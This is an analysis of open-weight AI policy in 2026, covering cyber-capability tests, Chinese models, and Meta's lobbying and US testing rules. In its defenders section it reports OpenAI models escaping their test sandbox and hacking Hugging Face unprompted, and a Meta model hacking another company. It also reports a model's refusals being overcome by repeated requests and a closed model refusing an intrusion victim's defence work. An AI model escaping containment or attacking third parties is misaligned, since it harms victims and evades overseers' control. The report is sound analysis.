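The evidence on cyberattacks is considerably stronger than it was in 2024. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, some of which require a decade or more of experience, and on simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched the older Opus 4.5. These networks had no active defenders, so the results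 do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that a newer open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

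These results show that criminals can get a capable hacking assistant that no company can monitor or switch off. They don't measure how many extra attacks will follow, because some criminals would have got the same help from a closed service. The 2024 biology studies are a poor guide to current models. In one, by OpenAI, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of bioweapons planning, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI interpreted this as no significant marginal risk, while Johns Hopkins interpreted it as a warning about later models. Both interpretations are possible because the study was small and could easily have missed a real effect.

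Controlled trials would help settle the matter. Researchers could take three similar groups of people and give one an open model with its safeguards removed, another a closed model with its safeguards in place, and the third only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Investigators could also record which models criminals used in real attacks, and whether they had first tried closed services and been refused.

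### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Both sides found support in an incident at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had caused a security breach that Hugging Face had reported the week before (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026). The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

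Hugging Face said that a closed model had refused to help it respond to the intrusion, and that it could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model. The Next Web reported more modestly that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, helped in the defence. Supporters of open weights concluded that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that systems able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. But the closed model refused because of its developer's policy, and the developer could make exceptions for verified security teams. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders need access to strong models, but weaker evidence that everyone else should have it.

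It also undermines the idea that keeping weights private makes a model safe, since the models behind the attack were closed. But if OpenAI could lose control of a model during a test, a typical downloader with fewer staff and weaker security is unlikely to do better. MIRI had warned in 2024 that some future models might be safe only in the hands of organisations able to contain them. Chan and Ortutay report that one of Meta's models also hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published his August essay. They identify neither the model nor the victim, so although the case shows that Meta has control problems too, it provides little evidence about open weights.

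Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Papadatos gave the reason that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument about computing power, because a hospital could use a model to find every flaw in its systems and still have to wait for suppliers to fix them, or for a time when it can safely take equipment offline. Large technology companies may well stay ahead of attackers while hospitals and small towns fall behind.

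Data on repair times could help resolve much of this. If, after a strong open model appears, organisations fix newly discovered flaws faster than criminals exploit them, Zuckerberg is probably right. The data would need to cover hospitals and utilities separately, because gains at better-funded organisations could obscure their losses in an average.

### Whether US limits would only move users to Chinese models

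The most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its tests because they were candidates for the strongest open model on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. Forlini describes Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, as a rival to the best American models. If the United States had stopped its companies from publishing weights that summer, criminals would still have had the strongest open models, and American developers would have lost the main domestic alternatives.

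This makes Meta's argument stronger than it was in 2024, when Withers could reasonably assume that American releases mostly helped China catch up. His own proposal would now permit most American releases. Muse Spark Open is behind the best Chinese open models, so publishing it gives a Chinese laboratory little that it could not get domestically. Meta's argument does not apply to a model well ahead of anything China has published, and a restriction limited to such models could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several months. The NTIA similarly wrote that restrictions would depend largely on other countries adopting similar ones.

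It is less clear how many users would switch, though low prices attract some. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices, and that Kimi K3 had done very well at design in early tests. But Replit benefits from cheap models, and Forlini argues that everyone opposing a ban on Chinese models had a business reason to do so. A bank or defence contractor might prefer a closed American model to an open Chinese one, even at a higher price.

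Usage records could show what people use instead when an American option disappears. Meta kept its new flagship closed from April 2026 until October, and in June the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market for a time. Hosting companies could check whether their customers moved to Chinese open models or to other American models in those months.

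## Lobbying Congress and the Trump administration

The federal government has not restricted the release of American open-weight models, but Meta's lobbying may not be the reason. Although Meta spends more on federal lobbying than any other technology company, much of that lobbying concerns other subjects, and officials had begun choosing not to restrict open weights before President Trump returned to office.

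### What Meta spends, and on what

Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills and issues they discussed. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, and Amazon spent $17.89 million, according to Bloomberg figures that the education company DeepLearning.AI cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

The quarterly figures below come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), the data company Quiver Quantitative, the campaign group Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and Gold.

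| Quarter | Meta's federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $5.8 million | Axios |
| October to December 2025 | $6.5 million | Axios |
| January to March 2026 | $7.08 million | Quiver Quantitative |
| April to June 2026 | Nearly $6 million | Issue One |
| July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |

Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than the roughly $19.8 million it spent in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter, when it signed the joint letter and Zuckerberg published his essay, it spent only about $100,000 more than a year earlier. If Meta lobbied harder for open weights in 2026, it must have lobbied less on other issues or done most of its campaigning in public, which these figures don't include.

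Nobody outside Meta can work out from the totals what it spent on open weights. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, which Quiver Quantitative reproduces, Meta listed about 40 bills, roughly half of them on the safety or privacy of children. It also listed digital taxes, encryption, undersea cables and visas for skilled workers. Several of the bills deal with AI:

- the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules;
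- the RISE Act, which would limit developers' liability when professionals such as doctors use their tools;
- the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China;
- the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangers.

Meta did not mention open weights, but it listed "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", which could include them. Companies don't have to disclose which side they took on a bill or how they divided their money between subjects.

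Most of what is publicly known about Meta's specific lobbying efforts concerns issues other than open-weight AI. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity for the industry to the Kids Online Safety Act. Meta hired Bill McGinley, formerly the top lawyer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and paid him $120,000 for the second half of 2025. He reported lobbying the White House on technology companies and trade talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE, Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026).

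### Export controls and state laws

The ENFORCE Act of 2024 was the closest Congress came to addressing open weights. It would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to put export controls on AI models, but it did not become law. Two months before House members introduced the bill, Meta told the NTIA that export controls on encryption had backfired, an argument that applies equally to the bill.

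On state laws, Meta asked in the same filing for federal legislation that would set common standards across the country. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, lists Meta in *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* among the companies pushing for "blanket AI preemption", meaning a federal law that would ban state AI laws. This would differ from the request in Meta's filing if Congress removed the state rules without replacing them.

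A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot keep them out of a single state, so a strict law in one large state could affect releases nationwide. A legal commentary on Mondaq pointed out that Colorado's AI Act put duties on the developers of high-risk systems without exempting open-source ones. Meta would therefore have good reason to want a single federal rule, even if it expected that rule to be fairly demanding.

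### Llama for the military, and the 2025 export rule

In November 2024, after reports that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Its acceptable use policy had previously banned military uses. The reports were awkward for Meta because the policy had kept American agencies from using Llama but had not stopped the Chinese researchers. The change did not reduce what China could do with the models, but it gave Meta a better answer to critics who said its releases mainly helped China, since American forces could now use them too.

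Two months later, on 13 January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule for advanced chips and AI models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule barred companies from exporting the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the most trusted group of countries could store such weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted openly published models.

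Under the rule, a company that wanted to keep a powerful closed model in a foreign data centre faced demanding conditions, but it faced none if it gave the weights to everyone, including people in China. *The open-weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this left most open-source development outside the system of controls. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but this did little for Meta's open models because the Biden administration had already exempted them.

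### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and Meta responded in March. The plan, released in July, encouraged the use of open-weight models and described them as having "geostrategic value". Mondaq called this the most favourable federal position on open models to date. The plan also let developers decide whether and how to release their models, the freedom Meta had defended in 2024.

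Meta's 2024 filing contains its most detailed list of requests, so it is a useful one to compare with the plan.

| What Meta asked for in 2024 | What the plan offered in 2025 |
|---|---|
| As few restrictions on open models as possible | Encouragement, and no new restrictions |
| Freedom for developers to choose how to release | The same |
| More money and speed for the AI Safety Institute | A role for the renamed institute in testing models for security risks, but no budget |
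| Common national standards in place of differing state rules | Advice to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but no national standards |
| Open source as a central part of foreign policy | Support for exporting American AI to allies, including models but not only open ones |

The administration gave Meta most of what it wanted on model releases but less of what it wanted the government to build. Its plan recommended, but did not guarantee, better access to computing power for startups and researchers, and a year later the signatories of the joint letter were still asking for it. The plan also did not settle the rules on training data. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg was still asking the government to loosen them in August 2026.

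### The argument over testing in June 2026

Relations were less comfortable the following summer, when officials pressed Meta by email to let the government review its AI models. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 had invited developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, so that officials could look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on New York Times reporting, stated that by late June Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to such reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May.

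Muse Spark, Meta's flagship at the time, was a closed model, so the dispute was about whether Meta would let officials see its best model at all. Arguments about the value of publishing weights had little bearing on it. The dispute is also some evidence that the administration did not simply do what Meta wanted.

The reviews were voluntary, but companies had reason to take them seriously. The administration had just forced two Anthropic models off the market for a time. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the rules, and executives thought skipping a review would be risky if someone later found a safety problem, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later called the scheme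 "voluntary" in name only.

### Kimi K3 and the July coalition

On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Washington began debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling an American one. The administration had several tools available, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In 2025 officials had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. They had also considered publishing advice against using Chinese models and putting their developers on the Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from using the models without a licence.

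There was also speculation that restrictions might cover open models more generally (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The joint letter of 24 July responded to this speculation. Meta signed it, but Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Shepard also pointed out that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer and writer Simon Willison interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights, and thought the signatories had reason to worry after what had happened to Anthropic.

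Anthropic published its own position three days later, calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei wanted the government to test open models as well as closed ones.

### The August exemption

On 4 August officials told AI companies at a White House meeting that the voluntary tests would exclude open-weight models. Only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would have to submit them, Ramkumar reported. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relayed Bloomberg reporting that Chinese open models would also be exempt. The testing framework is not public, but Axios reported that officials had included a statement that nothing in it should count as restricting open models after their release.

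Meta benefited because it could publish a model such as Muse Spark Open without going through the tests. It might also avoid the tests for its closed models, because Ramkumar's sources expected the rules to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but thought Meta might fall outside them. If so, the June argument ended partly because Meta's models were weaker than its rivals'. The rules could come to cover Meta as its closed models improve.

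Like the 2025 export rule, the exemption has the odd effect of letting a developer avoid review by choosing the kind of release it cannot undo. The practical argument for it is that American testers cannot make Moonshot submit a model before publishing it, so testing only American open models would slow them down while their Chinese competitors went ahead. But officials could have asked American companies to submit open models voluntarily, as they did with closed ones, and a 30-day wait is a small drawback if a test finds something serious.

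The exemption of US open-weight models from White House AI review may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reported that open models could still face review if their abilities improved sharply.

### Where the disputes stood in December

Officials had still not published the framework by mid-October, and it remained unclear which models it covered, a problem Conner (2026) complained about in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. This uncertainty matters for Meta, which now has both open-weight and closed models.

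The federal government has chosen narrower measures than a ban on Chinese models. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by 15 October the government had no comprehensive new policy on distillation and had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over it. Zhou described a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences by American companies and support for domestic alternatives. This is close to what Zuckerberg asked for in August, when he opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, though the purchase bans do restrict one large customer, the government itself.

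The White House's support for open weights also has limits. In August it published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The omission doesn't restrict anyone, but it is a little surprising because the administration had credited open models with geostrategic value.

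On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying on the issue and citing lower AI costs among the benefits of open-weight models.

### Did Meta shape these decisions?

Zuckerberg had access to the administration. In 2026 he joined the White House's advisory council on AI, and Issue One says the White House later intervened to spare him from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. If so, officials did Meta a considerable favour, though one unrelated to open weights. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, who also support open weights, joined the council too, and both of their companies signed the July letter.

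The order of events makes it hard to give Meta most of the credit. Biden's officials advised against restrictions in 2024 and exempted published weights from the export rule in January 2025, so the policy did not start with Zuckerberg's access to Trump. Zuckerberg published his August essay six days after a meeting where officials told companies about the exemption. The joint letter came eleven days before that meeting, early enough to have had an effect, but Meta was one of 25 initial signatories and did not lead the effort.

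Lobbying spending does not explain much either. Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a fifth of what Meta spent, and then helped lead the campaign. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million that quarter and still failed to get open models tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies do not all want the same thing, so the total is weak evidence of which way they pushed policy.

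Competition with China is a better explanation, but it is incomplete because the same Chinese success could have led the administration either to restrict open models or to exempt them. Kimi K3 first prompted talk of restrictions, and the exemption came only afterwards. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that officials may have wanted more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

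Officials' own views were probably the deciding factor. The administration had committed to encouraging open models a year before the July letter. Around the time of the August meeting, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, according to Guancha. An official with those views needed little persuading. But companies may have helped form those views, and Meta had been arguing for open models since 2023.

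Meta's influence was probably greatest in that earlier period, when it was one of the few large American companies releasing leading open models. Officials who wanted an American alternative to closed AI could point to Llama. By the summer of 2026, Meta's flagship model was closed, and Nvidia, Microsoft and hundreds of others were arguing for open models. The August exemption would probably have happened without Meta. Drafts of the framework from before and after the July letter, or records of officials' meetings with each company, would be a much better test of Meta's influence than spending totals, but the administration has not released even the final version of the framework.
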